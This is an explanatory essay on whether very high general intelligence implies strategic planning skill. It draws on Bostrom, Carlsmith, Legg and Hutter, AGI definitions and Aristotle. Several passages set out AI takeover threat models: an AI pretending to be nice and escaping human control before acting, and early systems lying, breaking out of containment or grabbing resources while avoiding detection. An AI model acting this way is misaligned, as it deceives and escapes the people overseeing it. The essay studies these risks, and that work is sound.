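# Does High General Intelligence Make an AI an Effective Strategic Planner?

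## The question and why it matters for AI risk

In late 2026, AI systems are proving famous conjectures that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations, but the best publicly available models lose money when people put them in charge of small businesses.

Both facts bear on a common assumption in writing about AI risk, that an AI with very high general intelligence would also be good at strategic planning. General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including new ones. Strategic planning means choosing and revising a long series of actions toward a distant goal, under uncertainty and among other agents who react. Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe depend on the system being able to devise long plans and carry them out in the real world, against human opposition, with little practice. If the assumption is false, or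 only partly true, an AI that is brilliant at science might still be bad at plotting against people, and people would have more time to notice and respond.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, usually a language model that developers have connected to tools and a memory. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a typical agent's work as a loop of assessing, acting, observing and reassessing. This loop doesn't guarantee a good plan, and an agent may have permission to keep acting while its errors accumulate. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, shifting it toward actions that earn more numerical reward. A world model is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings behave, which it uses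 to predict the results of actions. The horizon of a plan is how far ahead it reaches, in steps or in time. It might be minutes or hours for fixing a bug and years for growing a company.

### Where strategy enters the risk argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book, humans owe their dominant position to cleverer brains, so a machine that surpassed those brains in general intelligence could become very powerful. Humanity's fate would then depend on the machine, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, lists this step as a separate premise, "Superpower", which states that an early superintelligence would be clever enough, and well enough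 equipped physically, to take control of everything on earth that it could use, people included. Other premises on the map, such as the thesis that cognitive ability does not determine a system's final goals, concern what the machine would want.

Bostrom develops that premise by describing six "cognitive superpowers", which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises: intelligence amplification (the system improving its own intelligence), strategizing (achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition), social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. The book's illustrative takeover depends a good deal on strategizing. The AI improves itself, settles on a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice, escapes human control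 if it needs to, and only then acts in the open. Without a competent plan, an AI with great skill at hacking or persuasion might cause only a series of incidents.

Bostrom does not assume that all six abilities arrive together. AI systems might have very different skill profiles, and a system with a few narrow strengths could use them to acquire the rest. For example, a system that excels at AI research could build itself social skills. This is a serious reply to anyone who points to a model's current weakness in strategy, but the system would still have to acquire the missing skill. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that gaining a capability can require trial and error, some of it limited by the pace of real-world feedback.

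The definition of superintelligence also makes the inference from general intelligence to strategic ability look stronger than it is. Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, which presumably include strategy. One critique, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), calls this definition "provocative but fuzzy". Another essay, *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, argues that a system that outperforms the best humans at military, business and political strategy could model power accurately, "meaning that superintelligence implies strategic awareness". That is reasonable, but only because the premise already includes strategic superiority. It does not show that a system that became superhuman at mathematics, science and programming would also become superhuman at strategy.

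Some critics reject the link between intelligence and power altogether. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that the much larger growth in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom suggests that a supercomputer is to a human as a human is to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse.

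Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds the same link in a more general version of the argument, which has three steps: superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad by human standards, and systems with bad goals will be able to take control of the future from humans. The last step lists "strategic scheming", along with technology design, as an ability that might let AI destroy humanity quickly. In a slower version of this step, AI systems gradually accumulate power and resources because of their far greater intelligence. The slower version does not mention strategy, but accumulating power over years among rivals who also want it is clearly a strategic task.

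Carlsmith's own argument, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, does not start from general intelligence at all. It has six premises and ends in existential catastrophe by 2070, an outcome to which Carlsmith gave roughly 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later. It concerns systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
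- Agentic planning: the system uses models of how the world works to choose plans that serve its objectives, and then carries those plans out.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

Existing systems show that an AI can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans ahead, but it models only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it produces the plan to promote its own objectives. The test for strategic awareness is fairly modest. The system's models should be good enough for it to answer a question such as "what would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off" as well as a person could, and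 it should use those models when it plans.

The three properties do not guarantee that a system plans well, even if it accurately understands what power would bring. Carlsmith includes skill at strategy only as one of the tasks that may count toward advanced capability, and a system can qualify through science or hacking instead. Carlsmith treats the success of a system's bids for power as a separate premise, and calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith tightened the conditions. Planning must drive the system's behaviour, which does not follow from the capacity to plan. The system must also be coherent enough over time to execute its chosen plan without dropping it for other priorities, and it must care about consequences far enough ahead to win power and then use it.

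Sienicki and Sienicki treat strategic competence as a separate dimension from capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and persistence. They define it as the ability to anticipate how other agents will respond, allocate resources, revise plans, and adapt when the first actions fail. They grant that it may overlap with skill at technical tasks, and their framework is conceptual, with no scale for measuring any of the five dimensions. The framework is useful because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a scenario in which an AI outmanoeuvres the people trying to stop it. They have to explain why the system would have the abilities to do so.

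### Four claims inside the inference

If the explanation is simply "because it is so intelligent", it rests on four claims:

1. What makes a system good at many intellectual tasks also makes it good at planning.
2. Practical judgement comes with it.
3. The system can work out missing knowledge without trial and error.
4. The system can carry out a better plan, and the plan will succeed against opposition.

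The claim about planning is that it shares a cause with general intelligence. Whatever lets a system prove theorems, write software and diagnose illnesses (better search, better abstraction, a richer world model) may also let it break a distant goal into steps and keep them in order. Or long plans may require something that isn't needed to perform well on self-contained problems.

Practical judgement, which philosophers call practical wisdom, is the ability to see what a particular situation requires. Someone can reason impeccably from a misreading of the situation. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* surveys research on human expertise and reports that careful deliberation over all the options is typical of novices, who often do poorly anyway because they do not know which features of the case matter. If the same is true of machines, more reasoning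 power may not fix poor judgement.

Hands-on experience is knowledge gained by acting in a domain and seeing what happens. A planner who has never run a company, a campaign or a covert operation lacks it. The phrase "with little practice" in the risk scenarios rests on the claim that reasoning can fill this gap. Even if that claim is wrong, AI could still be dangerous, because a system might get its experience in simulation or from many copies working at once. But such practice takes time and resources, and people may be able to see it.

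Whether the claim about execution holds depends on the world as much as on the planner. Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and much less from exceptional skill at scheming. A commenter on the essay replied that one system could in principle combine a great physicist's abstract understanding with a politician's social intuition, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Such a system would be a formidable opponent, but the reply takes the claim about practical judgement for granted, because it assumes that training on the right data would supply the social intuition.

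### What "implies" could mean

People who say that intelligence implies strategic skill may have any of three relations in mind, and different evidence bears on each.

They may mean that it is true by definition. Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and being asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Under such a definition, a system is unintelligent to the extent that it plans badly, so no business trial could refute the implication. But a system's record in mathematics would no longer establish how intelligent it is. One would have to check its planning separately, so the original question would remain open.

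They may mean that systems that score higher on a broad range of intellectual tasks have a strong tendency to plan better. Counterexamples do not refute a tendency, but its strength and source matter. A correlation found among humans, who share a brain design and all grow up acting in the physical and social world, may not carry over to systems that learned mostly from text.

Or they may mean that strategic skill appears above some level of ability, whatever happens below it. Many writers on superintelligence probably mean this, and it is the hardest version to test. The failures of present models count against a strong tendency but are only weak evidence against a threshold, because its defenders can always place it higher. For the claim to be more than a way of avoiding the evidence, they need to explain why greater ability would eventually make up for missing experience or poor judgement.

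### How much strategic skill is enough

Arguments for AI risk do not require a perfect strategist. Carlsmith notes that the systems in question need not outperform humans in every strategically relevant domain, and warns against assuming that "better than human" means "arbitrarily capable". Success in a contest for power depends on the system's ability and the strength of its opposition. Limits on prediction, such as the growth of small errors in a weather model over time, constrain every planner, but Sotala points out that they do not show that humans are near the limit. A machine that could predict only slightly further ahead than its opponents might have a useful advantage. Sienicki and Sienicki also observe that an error can have large consequences without involving any planning against anyone.

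However, the opposition may be stronger than comparisons with individuals suggest. An AI that far outperforms the best human workers may still not outperform the best human organisations equipped with the best available technology, which by then would include other AI systems. How much strategic ability is enough therefore depends on the opposition. It might be quite modest against careless overseers but approach Bostrom's threshold against an alert and well-equipped civilization.

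Strategic skill also affects whether a system would attempt a takeover. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million, with a 50% chance of success. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how content she is with her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught. An AI that could take over the world easily and by many routes would hardly need to consider the risk of failure. A mediocre strategist would need to consider it, and might be deterred if it knew it was mediocre, but it might try and fail if it overrated its own plans.

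Carlsmith calls failed attempts of this sort warning shots. Early systems lie, break out of contained environments or grab resources, and people catch them. If strategic skill lags well behind scientific skill, there should be more warning shots and more time to learn from them. Carlsmith doubts that we can rely on this lag, because understanding why power is useful may be closely related to understanding how to avoid getting caught. If so, the period of open, clumsy attempts could be short or missing altogether, even if AI capabilities in general improve gradually.

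## Whether planning is part of general intelligence by definition

Psychologists and AI researchers have defined general intelligence in many ways. Planning is central to some definitions and almost absent from others, so anyone who says that a very intelligent AI would by definition be a good strategist has to specify which definition they mean.

### What the main definitions include

The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed the pattern to a general factor, g. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the view now popular among psychologists, that abilities form a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it, so someone can have a high g and also an unusually good ear for music. Planning usually counts among the abilities that g supports. A statement signed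 by 52 experts in the 1990s describes intelligence as a very general capability that involves, among other things, the ability to "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly".

How much follows from this depends on what g is. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews critics of factor analysis, the statistical method that extracts g from test scores. A single common cause would explain the correlations between tests, but so would other causal structures, and factor analysis can't show which one is correct. More cautiously, we can treat g as shorthand for the correlations themselves. A high g then predicts good planning only in populations where someone has measured both, mainly humans.

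Legg and Hutter give a further reason not to apply g to machines. IQ tests are designed on the assumption that the person taking them is not just a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. A computer could be just that, and might score respectably while being nearly useless at anything else. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have assembled their own test batteries largely without reference to psychologists' work. The usual batteries cover exam questions in many subjects, school and competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. None requires a model to pursue a goal for weeks, so a high average score is at best indirect evidence about long-range planning.

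Legg and Hutter, two AI researchers who later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a definition that would apply to any machine. They surveyed existing definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
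- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, and the result, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence". Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable.

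Planning matters to this definition because it can raise V. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and earns sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. An agent that looks only one step ahead will keep resting, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb and score higher. Legg and Hutter don't set a fixed planning horizon, because any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

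An agent with the highest possible Υ would therefore be an ideal planner. Legg and Hutter identify it as AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible future and that no real computer could run. For lesser agents, a high Υ guarantees good planning in simple environments, but not in complicated ones full of rivals, because complicated environments get so little weight. If one environment takes 100 bits more to describe than another, it gets about 10^(−30) of the other's weight. An oil market or a parliament takes far more bits to describe than a playground slide, so an agent could fail completely at business and politics and lose almost nothing from its score. Similarly, the chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low Υ because it can only play chess, which has a small weight.

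One might object to the weights. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. With different weights, complex strategic environments could count for much more, and a different agent might rank highest.

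*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. The definition separates intelligence from skill because a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can become highly skilled without being able to handle anything new. Under this definition, a very intelligent AI that had never run a political campaign might run its first one badly, but it should need fewer campaigns than a less intelligent system to become good at it, provided that politics falls within the range of tasks. Even the most efficient learner may need some experience, and the definition doesn't specify how much.

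*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the psychologists' taxonomy of mental abilities behind most modern IQ tests. It scores ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. Planning is part of one of them, on-the-spot reasoning, and is worth 1% of the total.

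Their sample question for planning is a travel puzzle. A 14-day trip must include four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, with a friend to meet in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. This is planning in the sense of putting steps in order, but the solver knows everything at the start, nobody reacts to the plan, and it never needs revising.

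GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57% overall, with full marks for planning but zero for long-term memory storage, which an agent would need in order to follow a plan for months. A system that could not plan at all could still score 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a simple sum can hide critical failures, and they recommend reporting a system's whole profile. They treat "self-sustaining AI", which can acquire resources and defend its own existence, as a separate milestone that might come before or after AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system that writes plans only when asked could get the same score as one that pursues them on its own.

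*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses a simpler working definition of AGI: an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. The definition explicitly excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Because it requires expert-level performance on only most computer tasks, a system can also qualify while failing at a minority of them, which could include strategy. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in this sense. When Mollick asked it to launch a business, it produced a plan that would have been impressive from a team of MBA students. Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

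Other definitions require more. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that Google DeepMind's definition covers metacognitive skills (thinking about one's own thinking), which include planning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a test by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. An AI that passed it repeatedly would have some strategic skill. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out that AI may meet different definitions at very different times because its current abilities are so uneven. An announcement that AGI has arrived may therefore be very weak evidence that the system can plan.

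### Achieving goals or solving abstract problems

If intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, the claim that intelligence implies good planning is trivially true, because bad planners tend to miss their goals. But this definition makes it hard to distinguish intelligence from power. Dwarkesh Patel drew this conclusion from the exchange about Trump, Xi and Putin, and added that by the same definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

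Patel considers defining intelligence instead as skill with abstract concepts, such as rotating shapes in one's head. This definition separates intelligence from power, but it makes the link between intelligence and planning an empirical claim. The most powerful people are not the best at abstract reasoning, and Patel guesses that extreme power might correlate even more weakly with it than with height. Commenters objected. One asked whether ten more IQ points would make Trump more effective, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can contribute to power without being the same thing, but a definition can't settle how much it contributes.

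The forum essay *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* similarly points out that someone who loses their legs can achieve fewer goals in many environments but hasn't become less intelligent. For the same reason, it objects to calling companies superintelligent. A company can be more competent than any individual in many domains, but it has staff, money and legal rights that an individual lacks.

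Legg and Hutter's definition can avoid part of this problem. It averages over many environments, and ruling the Soviet Union is only one of them. To compare Stalin with a physicist, we would have to put both in the same series of positions and see how each did. The definition also counts expected rather than actual success. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth round, any intelligent player would answer "Yes", but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player too dim to notice the pattern might answer "No" and survive. Answering "Yes" was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew.

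A careful definition based on goals therefore doesn't have to equate intelligence with power. However, it makes intelligence much harder to observe, because a record of success also reflects luck and starting position. Commenters on another forum essay, *The Futility of Intelligence*, discussed a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row. One in sixteen generals of ordinary ability would do the same by chance. Suppose a skilled general always wins. If we initially thought this general had a 50% chance of being skilled, four wins should raise that to about 94%. If only one general in a hundred is that skilled, the probability after four wins is only about 14%.

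The essay argues that "intelligence" explains nothing. It takes a sentence in which an AI uses superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so conquers the world, and removes the reference to intelligence. The sentence is just as informative without it. One commenter replied that "the cheetah won the race because it was fast" is a good explanation, since it rules out a head start or lazy competitors. The commenter is right, but the explanation works because we can time a cheetah before the race. Intelligence could explain or predict strategic success in the same way only if we had measured it by something other than strategic success.

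If we measure general intelligence by abstract problem solving, there is some evidence that it is linked to strategic planning. The same commenter observed that if you read Clausewitz's *On War* to a dog, it will just wag its tail. Humans did not evolve separate mental modules for chess and submarine warfare, yet they are far better than dogs at both, which suggests a shared general ability. The critic answered that generals and chess players need largely different knowledge, and suspected that general ability matters less above a certain level. The comparison with dogs is good evidence that strategy requires some general ability, but much weaker evidence that more of it would keep producing better strategists, especially in machines whose strengths are unlike ours.

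### The "book smarts" reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think this division misses what they mean by "intelligence". In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, they complain that films depict intelligent characters as people who have memorised a lot of science facts and are bad at romance. They use the word for general mental competence in the real world, which tends to lead to success and includes social and strategic skill as much as physics.

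They illustrate this with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could start without a rook and still beat most people. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to you, you should doubt your own analysis. They call one agent "instrumentally efficient" relative to another, within a domain, if the second can't predict any way the first is failing to pursue its goals. Carlsen is efficient relative to most people but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program. They think people who imagine outwitting a superintelligence with a trick that any human opponent could see coming have not understood what "superintelligence" means.

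This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the risk because physicists don't run the world, since Yudkowsky and Soares were not predicting that a better physicist would run it. The chess example also separates ability from resources, because Carlsen wins with fewer pieces, so their notion of intelligence is distinct from power.

Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of general intelligence doesn't show that the abilities it covers occur together. Suppose a company builds a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but can't keep a shop solvent. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that it lacks general intelligence in their sense. That would preserve the link between intelligence and strategy, but only because they had not applied the term to this system. It would give us no reason to expect the company's next system to be better at running shops. Bostrom has defined intelligence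 as something like skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which also makes the link true by definition.

A related essay, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares the concept of intelligence to that of an engine. An engine is anything that turns non-mechanical energy into motion, and a rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside. If intelligence can also take many forms, it makes sense to define it by what it does. But then we can't infer a system's skill at strategy from its skill at mathematics without knowing something about how it works or how its developers trained it.

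Yudkowsky and Soares offer one small piece of evidence. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. In December 2024 they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether there were more effective methods, and it promptly listed many. Recognising a silly plan is part of strategy, but GPT-4o did not have to carry out any of its alternatives or adapt them when someone resisted.

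People still disagree about whether current systems are on the way to the general competence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Patel notes that these systems are getting smarter through training on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, but doubts that this kind of progress correlates strongly with power.

### How an average can hide poor planning

"Very high general intelligence" combines two separate dimensions, breadth and level of ability, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Measuring both dimensions with a single number requires averaging over tasks, and an average can hide a serious weakness.

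Suppose that a test of general intelligence covers three families of tasks, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Task family | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Programming | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Long-range planning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Weighted total | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

System A has the higher total, so by this measure it is more intelligent, but it is far worse at planning. Anyone who used the totals to choose between them would pick the wrong system to run a company and would be wrong about which one to fear as a strategic opponent.

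The ranking depends on the weights. B would score higher than A if planning counted for more than about 21% of the total and the other two families shared the rest. With the 1% weight Hendrycks and colleagues give planning, A would score 0.89 and B 0.75.

How well a high total indicates good planning also depends on how we combine the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy across all domains, and calculates totals with a range of exponents that change how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. If we replace the ordinary average in the example with a weighted geometric mean, A's total falls to 0.67. With a harmonic mean, which gives weak scores more influence, it falls to 0.53. B's total stays at 0.75 under both. These measures make a high total better evidence of good planning, but only because the people who chose them decided that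 a serious weakness should count heavily against a system.

A high enough total guarantees some planning ability. With the weights in the table, perfect scores in the other two families add up to only 0.8, so any system with a higher total must be able to plan a little. Guaranteeing a planning score of 0.75 would take a total of 0.95. If planning counted for only 1%, even a total of 0.99 would not guarantee any planning ability. And if the scale had no upper limit, as seems natural for superhuman abilities, no total would be high enough, because a large enough lead in science could offset any failure at planning.

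The example doesn't show that systems like A are common. If the training that improves a system's science and programming also improves its planning, such systems will be rare, and the total will be a good guide to planning ability in practice.

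## Practical wisdom and how it differs from intelligence

A person can be excellent at mathematics and hopeless at managing their own affairs. Aristotle offered an explanation in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observed that young people become good geometers, but nobody thinks a young person can have practical wisdom. A bright beginner can grasp mathematics because it deals with abstractions, but practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars, which people gain through experience over time.

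In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, won't make anyone healthy. Someone who knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to. Deliberation can fail because we don't know that heavy water is bad, or because we don't know that the water in front of us is heavy. In the second case, we will drink the water even if our reasoning is flawless.

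Aristotle says that the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras knew things that were remarkable, difficult and useless. He says they lacked practical wisdom because they didn't know what was to their own advantage. His model of practical wisdom is the Athenian statesman Pericles.

*The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) applies the point to AI, arguing that a machine can't have practical wisdom until it has learned from realistic data. That seems right, but it leaves open what counts as realistic and whether other people's written experience would be enough. A machine's experience also needn't depend on its age, since many copies can gather experience at once.

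### Cleverness serves any end

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to find and take the steps that lead to whatever goal we set. He calls cleverness admirable if the goal is noble and "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom includes cleverness but adds a true view of what is worth pursuing, so Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. A clever bad man will still get what he wants, but in Aristotle's view he will have got himself a great evil.

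People who say that AI lacks wisdom may mean that it has bad values or that it misjudges situations. Bad values alone wouldn't make an AI a less effective planner, so they wouldn't protect anyone from it. A poisoner has to know which mushrooms are deadly, just as a doctor has to know which meats are easy to digest, and neither needs the other's motives to know this. A dangerous strategist needs this kind of knowledge of particulars as well as cleverness. Aristotle discusses such knowledge mainly in connection with practical wisdom, but cleverness can't reliably achieve its goals without it.

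Bad ends don't necessarily make someone a worse planner. Aristotle says that vice corrupts judgement, but he means judgement about what to aim at. A more practical reason to hope that bad ends hinder planning is that people who lie and steal tend to lose allies, which most large plans need. But they lose allies only if others find them out, and the AI in Bostrom's takeover story pretends to be nice until it no longer has to.

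Aristotle also separates practical wisdom, which is the ability to command what should be done, from what he calls understanding, which is the ability to judge well what someone else says about practical matters. A person can therefore be a good critic of plans without having practical wisdom. When GPT-4o listed better methods than the film villain's, it was closer to criticizing a plan than to commanding one.

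### Knowing when to trust a rule

Modern psychologists have tried to describe wisdom by what it does. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, a paper by psychologists and computer scientists, start from the remark that "if we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom". Textbook problems have correct answers and supply the information needed to find them. Johnson and colleagues think wisdom is for the other kind, which they call intractable, and they list seven ways in which a problem can be intractable. Strategy can involve all of them:

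| Kind of problem | What makes it hard | Example from strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | Conflicting values have no common scale | A party can enter government only by dropping a principle |
| Transformative | The choice changes what the chooser wants | An activist considers taking public office |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or give them non-arbitrary probabilities | A state considers starting a war |
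| Chaotic | Small differences at the start grow large | A rumour may or may not set off a bank run |
| Non-stationary | The underlying pattern keeps changing | Rivals learn from each other's campaigns |
| Out-of-distribution | The situation is far outside past experience | A firm sells a product with no precedent |
| Computationally explosive | The best answer would take too much computation | A negotiator has to consider every offer and counter-offer |

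On their account, people handle such problems with rules of thumb and with stories about what causes what. One of their examples is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has already lost and asks what went wrong. Ron's rule of thumb might be "avoid the worst-case scenario". Rules like this often work well because they use only the most relevant information.

But rules can't be applied without facts, they often contradict each other, and they can stop working when circumstances change. Wise people therefore also use metacognition to look for missing information, choose between conflicting rules, and check whether the result makes sense. For example, Daphne is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. She is wise because she sees which of two good rules, "trust your judgement" or "trust people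 who know", fits the situation.

A strategist clearly needs most of practical wisdom. Four of the six metacognitive processes that Johnson and colleagues name would help a general or a chief executive pursue any aim: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, deferring to experts where appropriate, imagining several ways events could unfold, and noticing how the present case differs from earlier ones. Someone who can't do these things won't know when to seek advice or when to abandon a plan. Even a manipulator needs a version of the other two, seeking other people's perspectives and balancing their interests, although they sound more moral. A manipulator has to know what each member of a coalition will accept in order to hold it together, even without caring about any of them.

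Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite evidence that people with wise metacognition are more cooperative and more oriented towards the common good, and suggest that wise AI might be the same. In people, though, wise metacognition and cooperativeness may go together because of upbringing or shared emotions, which a machine might lack. Johnson and colleagues list as an open question whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends. Better metacognition would make an AI safer in ordinary use because it would ask for help when needed, but in a system with bad goals it would remove one of the weaknesses that people could otherwise rely on.

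In their May 2025 draft, Johnson and colleagues judged that AI systems were worse at metacognition than at using rules of thumb. Models often invented an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they had trouble judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. The best models had the beginnings of metacognition, such as deciding when to stop searching for an answer. Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* quotes Johnson comparing AI to a "child genius", a comparison similar to Aristotle's example of the young mathematician.

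### A chess move found by search or by practice

A distinction from computer science makes part of this more precise. The forum essay *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, written at the AI company Conjecture, separates two ways of choosing a good action. Direct optimisation compares possible actions at the time of choosing. Amortised optimisation applies a rule that stores the results of earlier search or practice. To amortise a cost is to spread it over time, and here the large effort of learning the rule is spread over many later uses, each of which takes little effort.

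In simplified form, direct optimisation chooses

a* = argmax over a of V(s, a)

where s is the situation, a is a possible action and V(s, a) is the estimated value of taking that action. "Argmax" means the action with the highest value. Amortised optimisation first learns a rule f from many past situations sᵢ with known good actions aᵢ*:

φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(aᵢ*, f_φ(sᵢ))

Here φ is the rule's adjustable settings, such as the connection strengths in a neural network, and L measures how far the rule's answer is from the good one. In a new situation s, the system just computes f_φ*(s).

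In a well-known chess sacrifice, White gives up a bishop for the pawn beside Black's castled king, brings a knight forward with check, and then brings the queen over to threaten mate. A player who had never seen it could find it by search, but the number of sequences to search grows very fast. With about 30 legal moves in each position, two moves by each side produce 810,000 sequences, and four moves by each side produce about 656 billion. An experienced player recognises the pattern at once but still has to calculate whether Black can bring a piece to guard the mating square in time, because that would defeat the attack.

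A search program can play chess arbitrarily well given only the rules and a great deal of computing power, while a purely amortised program would have to train on millions of games. The best game-playing programs combine the two methods. AlphaGo, for example, uses networks trained on past play to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and these guide its search. People also combine the two, acting mostly on habit and planning deliberately when a task is new and they have the energy.

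Rudolf Laine applies this distinction to wisdom in essays that won first prize in a competition, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Laine proposes that much of what we call wisdom is amortised optimisation, and that intelligence, when we contrast it with wisdom, is closer to direct optimisation. This would explain why we associate wisdom with age and intelligence with speed, and why wise people often can't justify their advice. The stored results can come from other people, and may not be the product of anyone's thinking. Some South American communities, for example, use a long traditional method to prepare manioc, a root that contains a slow poison. A clever newcomer who skipped the steps that seemed useless might fall ill twenty years later and never learn why. Aristotle similarly advises us to attend to the unproved sayings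 of experienced people as much as to proofs, because experience helps them see correctly.

Laine adds that wisdom in this sense needn't be morally good, so it is closer than Aristotle's version to what a dangerous strategist needs. But practical wisdom also requires judging whether a stored lesson fits the present case, which Johnson and colleagues attribute to metacognition. A chess network, for example, contains an enormous amount of stored practice but can't detect that its opponent is a child who would like to win.

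Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, point out that a game such as chess fixes in advance what counts as success, which actions are possible and which facts could matter. Outside games, none of these is fixed, which makes both methods harder to use. Search depends on predicting what each action will lead to. In chess the rules determine this, but a company considering a price cut has to guess how customers and competitors will respond. If its model of the market is wrong, more search will find a plan that does better in the model but not necessarily in the real market. *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* reports that direct optimisation has worked poorly where there are very many possible actions, where chance plays a large part, or where the planner sees only part of the situation. Business and politics have all three features.

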